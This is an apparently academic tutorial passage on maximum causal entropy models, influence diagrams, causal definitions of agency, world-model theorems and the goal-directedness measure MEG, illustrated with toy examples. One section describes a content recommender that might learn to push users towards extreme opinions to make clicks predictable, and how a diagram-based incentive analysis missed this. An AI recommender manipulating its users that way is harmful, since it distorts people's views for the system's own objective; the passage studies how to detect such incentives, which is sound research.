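For games, the causal version has been tested mainly on artificial players. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) tests how well it predicts strategies generated under other equilibrium concepts. Success at this would show that the forecast is robust to the choice of concept, but not that people play this way.

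### What a good fit shows

A model can predict well without describing anyone's reasons. The taxi model gave each road segment its own extra cost to represent things the map does not record. If drivers avoid a street, the model can fit this by giving the street a high cost, whether they avoid it because of potholes or out of habit. With enough features, the model could reproduce every recorded trip exactly and still predict new ones badly, so Ziebart and colleagues penalized large weights and tested the model on trips they had not used to fit it.

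The randomness in a fitted model also has more than one possible source. Suppose one landowner always tests and another never does. A model fitted to their pooled records will predict testing half the time and have a low β, although neither owner acts at random. The taxi model also pooled data from 25 drivers, so its randomness combines their mistakes, the differences between them and whatever they knew that the map did not show.

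### Different utilities, same behaviour

Knowing a person's policy perfectly is not enough to determine what they want. If people always chose the best option, a utility of zero for everything would explain any behaviour, because every option would be equally good. The soft rule excludes this explanation, since a person with no preferences would choose at random. But many other utility functions still fit the same policy, and some of them differ from each other by more than an added constant or a change of units.

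A neighbour of the landowner with β = 0.05 might have the same payoffs but also strong feelings about test results. A positive result pleases her as much as a gift of 52, and a negative one upsets her as much as a loss of 48. Before a test, the expected value of these feelings is 0.48 × 52 − 0.52 × 48 = 0, so they do not affect whether she orders one. After the result, she has the same feeling whether or not she drills, so it does not affect that decision either. The two women therefore have the same policy, and no amount of data from fields like this one could distinguish them.

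The landowner and the neighbour would behave differently from each other on a field where oil is present with probability 0.8, so that 76% of tests are positive. The neighbour's feelings now add 0.76 × 52 − 0.24 × 48 = 28 to the value of a test, so the neighbour orders one with probability 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the landowner. A forecaster who had picked the wrong utility on the first field would therefore predict poorly on this one, despite having predicted perfectly before.

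Observing the same person in several different problems therefore helps. In the taxi data, each new destination is a new problem with the same road costs. Road costs that fit trips to the airport only by chance are unlikely to fit trips everywhere else.

Maximizing causal entropy determines the policy but does not remove this ambiguity in the weights. If the forecaster had recorded the number of positive results as another feature, the weights on tests and on positive results could offset each other in this way, and the data would not determine either weight. A penalty for large weights would give a single answer, but only because the forecaster prefers small weights.

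### When people do not choose by the soft rule

Inferred utilities can also be wrong because the forecaster misunderstands how people choose. The soft recursion assumes that a person allows for the randomness of her later choices. She might instead follow the exponential rule at each decision while wrongly expecting to make the best choice at every later one.

A landowner like this, again with β = 0.05, drills with the same probabilities as before in each situation but tests with probability 0.68 instead of 0.59. Suppose a forecaster fits the maximum causal entropy model to her behaviour, with separate weights for drilling profit and the number of tests. He finds the right weight for profit, 0.05, but needs a weight of about 0.13 on each test to explain the extra tests. He concludes that each test is worth 2.65 to her after the fee, when in fact it costs her 5 and she does not enjoy testing.

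His model still reproduces her behaviour on this field exactly, so no check on similar fields would reveal the mistake. The mistake would show up if the laboratory began selling a test that reveals nothing, because she would buy it with probability 0.44 but he would predict 0.53.

Neither the simulated mechanic nor the agents in the pursuit game followed the soft rule that the causal model assumes. For each of the mechanic's actions, Ziebart and colleagues computed the value it would have if he acted optimally afterwards, added a random error, and had him take the action with the highest total. In the pursuit game, each agent followed the best policy for a randomly drawn planning horizon. The causal model predicted both well, which suggests that its forecasts can be accurate even when its choice rule is moderately wrong. But both experiments measured how well the model predicted actions,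 and a model can predict actions well with the wrong utilities.

The taxi data offer some evidence about which rule describes people better. Ziebart and colleagues compared their maximum entropy model with one in which drivers expect to choose perfectly later on. Without traffic information, the maximum entropy model matched at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, and the other model did so on 50.4%. The difference was clearer in the probability each model gave to the driver's actual route. The average logarithm of that probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the other model, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy.

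The rival rule is also harder to fit, because the problem is not convex. *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009) shows that a bound limits this difficulty. The function to minimize differs from a convex one by at most ln n for each decision, where n is the number of options.

Ratliff and colleagues also questioned whether planning explains everything a person does. A driver may choose a road because it leads to her destination, but she swerves because something is in front of her. Their model adds the two influences. One part computes the remaining cost of the trip on a simplified map, and the other responds to what the driver sees, without planning ahead. They tested the model on taxi drivers' turns and on pedestrians in an office. It can represent habits and reflexes that a pure planning model would have to treat as part of the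 person's goals.

### Options that nobody would take

The exponential rule gives every option some probability, however bad. This hardly matters with two options, but with many it can make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose a person has one good option and 1,000 bad ones, and β times the difference in value is 5. Each bad option has a weight of exp(−5) = 0.0067 compared with the good one, but their combined weight is 6.7. The model then predicts that she will choose the good option only 13% of the time.

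Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, avoid this by replacing Shannon's entropy with a measure from a family named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis. In the notation used here, their version is

$$W(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\Big[\tfrac12\big(1-\pi(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})\big)\Big].$$

For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, each term is p(1 − p). Like Shannon's entropy, this is zero for a certain choice and highest for a coin toss. But its slope stays finite as p approaches zero, so the reward for giving a bad option a tiny probability may not make up for the loss in utility. The best policy is

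$$\pi(a\mid h)=\max\!\Big(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\alpha}-\tau(h),\;0\Big),$$

where α sets the amount of randomness and τ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one option is better than all the others by α or more, it gets all the probability. The person with 1,001 options would then always take the good one, if α is no larger than the difference in value.

In the oil example, the two entropies give similar forecasts. Both columns below match average earnings of 15.07, which requires α to be about 53.6.

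| Choice | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Drill after a positive result | 0.96 | 1 |
| Drill after a negative result | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Drill without a test | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The predictions differ mainly after a positive result, where drilling is better by 62.5. Because this exceeds α, the Tsallis model predicts that the owner will always drill. If she even once does not, the forecast's log-loss is infinite.

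Lee and colleagues instead judge forecasts by the Brier score, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecast that is certain but wrong scores 1, the worst possible, and a forecast of one half for each of two options always scores 0.25. They prove that their policy has the smallest worst-case Brier score among forecasts that match the known averages, just as the Shannon version has the smallest worst-case log-loss. The choice of entropy therefore depends partly on how much it matters to the forecaster if something they ruled out happens.

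The tests were all simulations. On four standard problems in controlling simulated bodies, the method scored higher on average than existing imitation methods. This shows that a machine can learn a task well from a model that rules options out, but not whether such a model predicts people better.

### Agents that see only part of the state

The mechanic does not see the state of the car, and the landowner does not see whether there is oil. Under perfect recall, the forecaster can average over these unknowns, but the number of histories soon becomes too large to do this in practice.

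In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) instead give the agent a policy that depends on the latest observation and a memory with a fixed number of states. This keeps the policy small, but the problem is no longer convex, as in the case of the two clerks who cannot see each other's choices. The method starts with some policy, solves a linear approximation of the problem that is accurate near that policy, checks the answer and repeats. It ends at a policy that no small change would improve, but that may not be the best one. Djeumou and colleagues report that the method can handle tens of thousands of states, while most earlier methods could handle only tens.

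They also let the forecaster add what he knows about the task as a rule in formal logic, such as "reach the target and come back without leaving the road". The policy must then satisfy the rule with at least a given probability. In their experiments, which included a simulated robot driving over realistic terrain, the rules improved the learned policies and helped most when there were few demonstrations.

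Their causal entropy differs from the one used so far because they condition each action on the true state rather than on what the agent has observed. An owner who always tests, and drills exactly when the result is positive, has zero causal entropy in the earlier sense. By their definition it is 0.43 nats, because the test is sometimes wrong and so knowing whether there is oil does not determine whether she will drill.

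Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, had faced a related problem with robots in shopping malls and airports. They wanted a robot to learn from example paths how people move through a crowd, but its sensors covered only part of the scene. They therefore extended inverse reinforcement learning to cases where the learner must plan with incomplete information.

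A forecaster can also be wrong about what the other person sees. Suppose a landowner has secretly read an accurate survey of her field. She never orders a test, and she drills exactly when there is oil, which is 40% of the time. A neighbour who thinks she doesn't know whether there is oil sees her reject a gamble with an expected payoff of 10 more often than she accepts it. If he assumes β is 0.05, he will conclude that drilling is worth −8.1 to her and that she must dislike it for non-monetary reasons. In fact she values money as much as anyone, and his error is leaving out an information arc from Oil to Drill.

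## Do the arrows mean causes, and which variables are decisions?

The neighbour misjudged the landowner because his diagram wrongly left out the arc from Oil to Drill. Authors disagree about what makes a diagram right. Some ask only that its tables give the correct probabilities, while others want every arrow to run from cause to effect. Another question is when a diagram should show something as a decision, since a person's choice has causes like any other event.

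### What an arrow asserts

Howard and Matheson used the term "influence diagram", but Howard later preferred the word "relevance". He took an arrow between two chance nodes to mean that knowing one variable helps to predict the other, not that one affects the other.

If that is all an arrow means, the one between Weather and Forecast in the umbrella example can point either way. In the reversed diagram, the forecast is "rainy" with probability 0.25, and the probability of rain is 0.72 after that forecast and 0.16 after any other. The two diagrams give the same probability to every combination of weather and forecast, so no record of past forecasts and weather, however long, could be evidence for one over the other. The best plan has an expected utility of 77 in both.

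They disagree about interventions, which force a variable to take some value and leave every other mechanism as it was. If the arrows are causal, an analyst can compute the effect of an intervention by deleting the forced variable's table and keeping the rest:

$$P(v\mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V_i\neq X}P(v_i\mid pa(V_i))\quad\text{for every } v \text{ in which } X=x,$$

and zero for every other v. Suppose a prankster makes the forecasting app show "rainy" every day, and the person goes on following her plan, so she always carries the umbrella. According to the first diagram, rain still has probability 0.3 and she averages 35. According to the second, the false forecast raises the probability of rain to 0.72 and her average is 56. The second answer is absurd, but nothing in the data rules it out.

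Strictly, the first diagram is not causal either, because rain this afternoon cannot cause a forecast made this morning. A causal diagram would need another node, such as air pressure, with arrows to both the rain and the forecast. It would give the same result as the first diagram for the prank, but not for every intervention. If aircraft seeded the clouds and made it rain, the first diagram would raise the probability of a "rainy" forecast from 0.25 to 0.6, although seeding cannot change a forecast that is already out.

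### How much of the diagram must be causal?

David Heckerman and Ross Shachter take a middle position in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), defining cause and effect relative to a set of decisions. Their approach requires arrows to have causal meaning only downstream of the decisions. Carrying an umbrella affects neither the weather nor the forecast, so the arrow between weather and forecast can point either way. In the oil diagram, however, reversing the arrow from Oil to Result would make Oil a descendant of Test, which would wrongly imply that ordering a test could change what is in the ground.

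According to *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a 1990s paper by Heckerman (2013), an advantage of this approach is that the analyst need not find a causal explanation for every dependence. Whether a dependence is causal may make no difference to the decision.

The definition starts from a simpler idea, unresponsiveness. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if it would have the same value whatever the decision maker chose. Someone who bets on a fair coin toss cannot change how the coin lands, so the outcome of the toss is unresponsive to her bet. Whether she wins is responsive, because the opposite bet on the same toss would have reversed the result. Her chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram with only the bet and the win would need no arrow between them to represent the probabilities correctly, even though the bet helps determine whether she wins.

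Heckerman and Shachter remedy this by redrawing the diagram in what they call canonical form. They put all the uncertainty about a decision's effects into variables that are unresponsive to it, here the coin, and make each responsive variable a fixed function of these variables and the decisions. Unlike the two-node diagram, the redrawn one shows the counterfactual that if she bet heads and won, she would have lost by betting tails.

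Everitt and colleagues go further and require every arrow to be causal in what they call a causal influence diagram. Information arcs can meet this requirement too, since what a person observes can affect what she does. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013), which dates from the 1990s despite its citation year, had already used the name for a special class of influence diagrams meant to represent causal dependence.

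Everitt and colleagues need the stronger condition because they ask which variables a decision maker would gain from controlling, as well as observing. For a single decision, their graphical test first deletes the useless information arcs. Controlling a variable can then be valuable, for some choice of numbers, exactly when a path along the arrows leads from it to a utility node. In the example of the program that recommends calories, physical activity passes because it affects fitness. The step count also passes, because a more accurate counter could improve the program's recommendations. The estimate of walking distance fails because the program has no use for it. Applied to the umbrella diagram with the reversed arrow, the same test would wrongly imply that forcing the forecast to be sunny could keep the decision maker dry.

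The two requirements coincide in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013), another paper from the 1990s. It represents interventions as "set decisions", which either force a variable to some value or leave it alone. If every variable has a set decision, then every variable is downstream of a decision, and all the arrows must be causal even under the weaker requirement. How much causal meaning a diagram needs therefore depends on which interventions the analyst wants to ask about.

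### When is a choice more than an event?

A causal diagram can describe the landowner without treating her as a decision maker. Her neighbour could make Drill a chance node and fill in its table from his records, with a 0.96 probability that she drills after a positive result, 0.13 after a negative one, and so on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting something the physical stance, because it relies on how the thing works and not on what it is for. In the intentional stance, the observer assumes the thing has goals and beliefs, and predicts it will do what serves those goals.

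Everitt and colleagues match the physical stance to causal graphs and the intentional stance to influence diagrams. To move from the first to the second, the analyst picks a variable as the decision, deletes its probability table and gives it an objective. The arrows stay the same. The analyst must then solve the diagram to replace the deleted table. MacDermott and colleagues explain that, for Dennett, this step is justified when it helps to predict behaviour.

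The two stances can fit the same records but lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the payoff from a successful well falls from 100 to 10. The neighbour's table still gives a 0.96 probability of drilling after a positive result. In the influence diagram, drilling now has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −5, so with β = 0.05 its probability falls to 0.44.

### Finding decisions by experiment

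*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this difference into a test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect shape to block a pipe, but it would keep that shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper contrasts this test with a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and others, which counts a system as an agent if naming a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. That proposal considers only what the system does, so it might classify the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for a single yes-or-no choice, because naming a goal cannot make the description any shorter.

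The test has four steps.

1. Give every ordinary variable a companion, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a chance node is its probability table, and the mechanism of a decision is its policy.
2. Find the arrows by experiment. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, force every variable except the second to some value and then change only the first. If the probabilities of the second change, draw the arrow. Do this for mechanisms as well as ordinary variables.
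3. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, make two further checks. Cut W off from everything it affects, and see whether V's mechanism still responds. Then cut V off from everything it affects, and see whether the response stops. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks.
4. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, mark V as a decision and W as a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

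The first check in step 3 shows whether W matters to the system for its own sake or only for its effects. The second shows whether V adapts because of its consequences.

An agent can adapt only to changes it has a chance to notice. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest imagining the same situation repeated many times. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the agent can learn about it. The experimenter waits until the agent's behaviour has settled before recording the new policy. An intervention on an ordinary variable happens in only one round, after the agent has settled on its policy.

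### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Finding it is worth 1. The ordinary variables form a chain from Choice to Position to Cheese found, and p and q describe the mechanisms of the last two.

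| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the first row, for example, going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The mouse switches sides if it learns that the cheese has moved or the ice has changed, so arrows run from both mechanisms to the mouse's policy.

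Only one of these arrows is terminal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse's policy no longer responds to how slippery the floor is. Position therefore matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese. Cheese found has no effects to cut, so the policy still responds to where the cheese is. It would stop responding to the cheese's location if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position. The method therefore marks Choice as a decision, Cheese found as a utility and Position as a chance node.

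A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But engineers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about programs trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The training process would adapt to a different world, but the finished program, whose policy no longer changes, generally would not.

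Many methods for learning causes from data assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. Janzing applied a similar idea to the ball that rolls through a device. An agent's policy violates the independence assumption because it changes in response to the mechanisms that determine its consequences. Kenton and colleagues conclude that these methods suit only systems without agents, and hope that their test can show where the assumption fails.

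### A diagram that misled its authors

The test exposed an ambiguity in an earlier safety analysis. Everitt and colleagues had considered a content recommender that might learn to push users towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram has no path from the user's later opinions to the recommender's utility, so they concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change those opinions.

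Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and therefore the program's policy, so the program adapts to the way it influences people. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not engineers fit the model this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can safely read incentives from an ordinary diagram only if no mechanism except a decision's depends on other mechanisms.

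### What the method takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and must break ties between equally good policies in a fixed way. Terminal arrows may enter only the mechanisms of decisions. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way. Decisions and utilities that are connected must belong to the same agent, and each agent must have at least one decision that leads to one of its utilities.

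The last assumption excludes some ordinary cases. The method counts a person and a robot that helps her as a single agent if both work for the same utility. It would also count the shipyard's managers as one agent, although Detwarasiti and Shachter already treat a team as one forgetful person. If two agents can each affect only the other's utility, the method can miss a decision. With weaker assumptions, the method still finds decisions, provided that the agent can notice and respond to the changes, but it may also mistakenly mark some variables as decisions.

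A more basic difficulty is that the analyst must first label which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object to this manual labelling, and an invented case shows why it matters. A controller runs an oil pump only if the oil price exceeds the cost of pumping and a sensor shows that the pump is connected to the well. If the analyst treats the price and the connection as ordinary variables that the controller reads, the controller follows one fixed rule and is a chance node. If the analyst instead treats them as parts of the mechanism that turns pumping into profit, the controller adapts to that mechanism, ignoring the price when the pump is disconnected, and so counts as a decision.

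The idea of repeated rounds is a partial answer. Whatever varies within a round is an ordinary variable, and whatever stays fixed across rounds is a mechanism. But the analyst still chooses what counts as a round. An oil price that changes daily is an ordinary variable if a round lasts a month, but could be a mechanism if a round lasts a minute.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the true utility, the method marks that utility's parents as utilities instead. If the model of the mouse ended at Position, for example, the mouse would seem to want to be on a particular side. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision is relative to the chosen variables. This is less of a problem for a follower of Dennett, who already regards a stance as something the observer adopts.

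*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) removes part of the problem by treating a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, so the utility needs no node of its own. A mechanism then counts as an agent if it responds rationally to such a function. The analyst chooses the standard of rationality and must still label the mechanisms.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), allows for degrees. They concede, however, that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues may better distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

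### What an agent must know to adapt

To switch sides for the right reason, the mouse must somehow register that the cheese has moved. A famous 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proves that some best regulator of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state, so the theorem doesn't settle how much an adaptable system must know, despite its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

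*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, anyone who knows an agent's utility function and its policy after each intervention on the environment can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, which affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment. It assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, and that the agent responds optimally to every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for instance by forcing it to a value or swapping its values. The agent may know which intervention has occurred, but it gets no chance to practise afterwards.

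Suppose the person in the umbrella example has no forecast. Taking the umbrella is better if the probability of rain is above 8/15, so at 0.3 she leaves it at home. Now someone tells her that, with probability r, aircraft will make it rain, and that otherwise nothing will interfere with the weather. The probability of rain becomes r + (1 − r) × 0.3, and she starts taking the umbrella when r exceeds 1/3. An observer who knows her utilities but nothing about the weather can work out the 0.3 from the value of r at which she switches.

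Her choices can similarly reveal the direction of an arrow. If she leaves the umbrella at home after learning that a prankster has forced the app to show "rainy", she is not treating the forecast as a cause of rain. Someone who relied on the reversed diagram, where the arrow runs from the forecast to the weather, would take the umbrella.

The theorem holds for almost all choices of numbers. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. Real agents also make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt prove a second version for agents that lose a small amount of expected utility compared with the best policy. When this loss is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing. A third theorem proves the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can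 use it to find nearly optimal policies after such changes.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge their risks well straight away, whatever the treatment, she must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A mouse that learns where the cheese is by trying both sides again does not need such knowledge in advance, so it can pass the test of Kenton and colleagues without meeting the conditions of this theorem.

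### New goals in the same surroundings

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose environment stays the same but whose goals change. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and follows a deterministic policy. For any goal made up of a sequence of at most n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

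If n is greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When an event has probability P = 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 101 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. An agent with half the best possible success rate needs 201 subgoals for the same accuracy. The bound is weak for rare events. When P = 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at 101 subgoals is 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might not distinguish the event from an impossible one.

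In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose the mouse is about to take 100 steps on the ice and must first bet on whether it will slip at most k times or more than k times. It gets its cheese only if it is right. Since it slips a quarter of the time, a competent mouse bets on more than k slips when k is well below 25 and on at most k slips when k is well above 25. We can infer how slippery the floor is from the value of k at which the mouse switches its bet.

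A second theorem shows that the long sequences are necessary. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal that it must reach with its next action, its policy might still put no limits on any of these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The proof requires an agent to be competent at only n suitable goals.

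The 2025 theorem yields less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. An agent that only has to pursue new goals can plan from the probabilities of what will happen next. If two variables change at the same moment, those probabilities usually fit an arrow between them in either direction, and the agent doesn't need to know which is right. An agent that must also cope with interventions, like the person whose app shows a false forecast, does need to know. Both theorems prove that an observer could extract the knowledge from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

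Later work relaxes some of the conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that change the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the other theorem to agents that randomize, whose policies give a poorer estimate, and to agents that see only part of the state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) seeks guarantees for single transitions instead of the whole environment, because general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* itself studies what an agent's memory must contain, rather than its policy. This question arises each month for the pig breeder, who cannot see whether the pig is ill.

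## How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

If one mouse goes to the cheese every time and another goes four times in five, a yes-or-no test of agency cannot show that the first pursues the cheese more strongly. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each mouse a score for how strongly it pursues the cheese. MEG makes Dennett's intentional stance measurable by treating a system as pursuing a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps an observer predict its behavior.

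### From a prediction to a score

To compute the score, an analyst needs a causal model of the system, a guess about which variables are decisions, and a utility function that the decisions might serve. The computation then has three steps.

1. For every expected utility that some policy can attain, find the policy with that expected utility and the highest causal entropy. Together, these policies describe pursuers of the goal at every level of skill.
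2. Pick the one that best predicts the observed behaviour, which means the one that gives the highest average log-probability to the choices the system makes.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that random guessing would achieve.

In symbols, if Π is the set of policies from the first step and |D| is the number of options at decision D,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*\in\Pi}\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\ln\pi^*(D\mid pa(D))-\ln\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

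MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees whether cheese is on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The first step gives the soft rule, in which the mouse goes to the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). If the mouse actually gets the cheese 80% of the time, the rule predicts its moves best when this probability is also 80%, which requires β = ln 2. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move a probability of one half would yield −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

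Predictions for the mouse that always goes to the cheese improve as β grows, and in the limit they are certain and correct. Their average log-probability is then zero, so this mouse scores 0.69 nats.

The score measures the evidence for the goal over chance. Each run of the first mouse typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by exp(0.19), or about 1.2, so 20 runs multiply them by about 47.

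### Why the units of utility do not matter

If getting the cheese has a utility of 2 instead of 1, and missing it has a utility of −2 instead of −1, the best β is half as large, but the predictions and the score stay the same. More generally, multiplying the utility by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG.

Doubling the utility would change the result if the utility went straight into the 2010 model of Ziebart and colleagues with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with the original utility and −0.018 with the doubled one, so the mouse would appear keener. (MacDermott and colleagues give these two figures next to the score of 0.19, but the figures are for the mouse that always succeeds.) For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the utility would make the model so overconfident that its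 predictions would be worse than a coin toss.

The analyst can also multiply the utility by a negative β. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for pursuing it, because a model with a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The landowner's worst plan, which is to order the test and drill only after a negative result, loses 25 on average but scores 1.39 nats, the same as her best plan. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that such consistent failure is not accidental. Anyone who prefers a signed measure can make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice.

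### What the score can and cannot exceed

MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln |D| over all the decisions. It cannot be negative because random choice is one of the policies in the first step, and the upper bound holds because no log-probability is above zero. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the unique best or unique worst policy. Each decision adds to the bound, so longer tasks allow higher scores, and a score of 5 nats may be high for one system and low for another.

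The log-loss theorem implies that, with perfect recall and a known utility, the score depends only on the policy's average utility. Every landowner who earns 15.07 on average therefore scores about 0.27 nats, including the one who always tests. Someone who knows her habits can predict her choices far more easily than those of the others, but her extra regularity does not come from pursuing money.

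The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. The landowner might wish for oil under her land, but the probability of oil is 0.4 under every policy. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the policy with the highest entropy is to choose at random, and the predictions are no better than chance.

### When the utility is unknown

An analyst often suspects that a system is steering something but does not know in which direction. A content recommender, for example, might influence its users' preferences in ways nobody has thought to specify. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues define the score as the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. The analyst can choose a set of target variables and include every utility function of those variables in the class.

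A utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese can favour getting it, favour missing it, or be indifferent. These are the only three cases because the units of utility do not matter. The next table also covers two other targets, the mouse's final position and that position together with the location of the cheese.

| Behaviour | Target: cheese obtained | Target: position | Target: position and cheese location |
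|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always gets it ends up on the left half the time, so a preference for one side doesn't explain its behaviour. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. A robot that obeys instructions is like the first mouse. If its owner sometimes asks for tea and sometimes for coffee, the drink alone doesn't explain the robot's behaviour well, so the analyst must include the instruction among the target variables.

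### Means that look like ends

A system that wants some result often has to control something else on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about such intermediate variables. Let D be the decisions, T the target and M another set of variables. If M d-separates D from T, then

$$\text{MEG}_T(D)\le\text{MEG}_M(D).$$

The proof turns any utility for T into one for M, by giving each value m the average utility that follows from it:

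$$U_M(m)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid M=m)\,U_T(t).$$

Because M separates the decisions from the target, P(T = t | M = m) is the same under every policy. Each policy's expected utility is therefore the same by either measure, and the analyst can make any prediction with a goal for M that they can make with a goal for T.

On the icy floor, for example, a mouse that always goes right has a MEG of 0.69 both for getting the cheese and for being on the right. Kenton and colleagues could establish by intervention that the mouse's position was only a means to the cheese, which MEG cannot show. MacDermott and colleagues call such an intermediate variable a pseudo-terminal goal.

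When the cheese moves from side to side and the mouse sees where it is, position alone does not separate the mouse's choice from its success, because the cheese's location influences both. The first mouse in the table therefore scores zero for position. Adding the cheese's location restores the separation and the score.

The theorem means that if today's choices can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, an analyst looking for signs of a goal about next week can examine tomorrow's state instead.

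### Computing the score

In a Markov decision process, each attainable expected utility has exactly one policy of highest causal entropy, and these policies differ only in β. The analyst can therefore find the best predictor with the learning rule for β, which raises β while the observed policy has a higher average utility than the soft policy and lowers β while the observed policy has a lower one. When the two averages match, the analyst computes the score. If the observed policy is the best possible, β keeps growing, but the score still converges.

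For an unknown utility, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Each time they adjust β, they also change θ in the direction

$$E_\pi[\nabla_\theta U_\theta]-E_{\beta,\theta}[\nabla_\theta U_\theta],$$

which raises the utility of outcomes that the observed policy reaches more often than the soft policy does. This search can get stuck at a false peak. The result is therefore only a lower bound, since a utility that the search did not find might predict the behaviour better.

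### Walking beside a cliff

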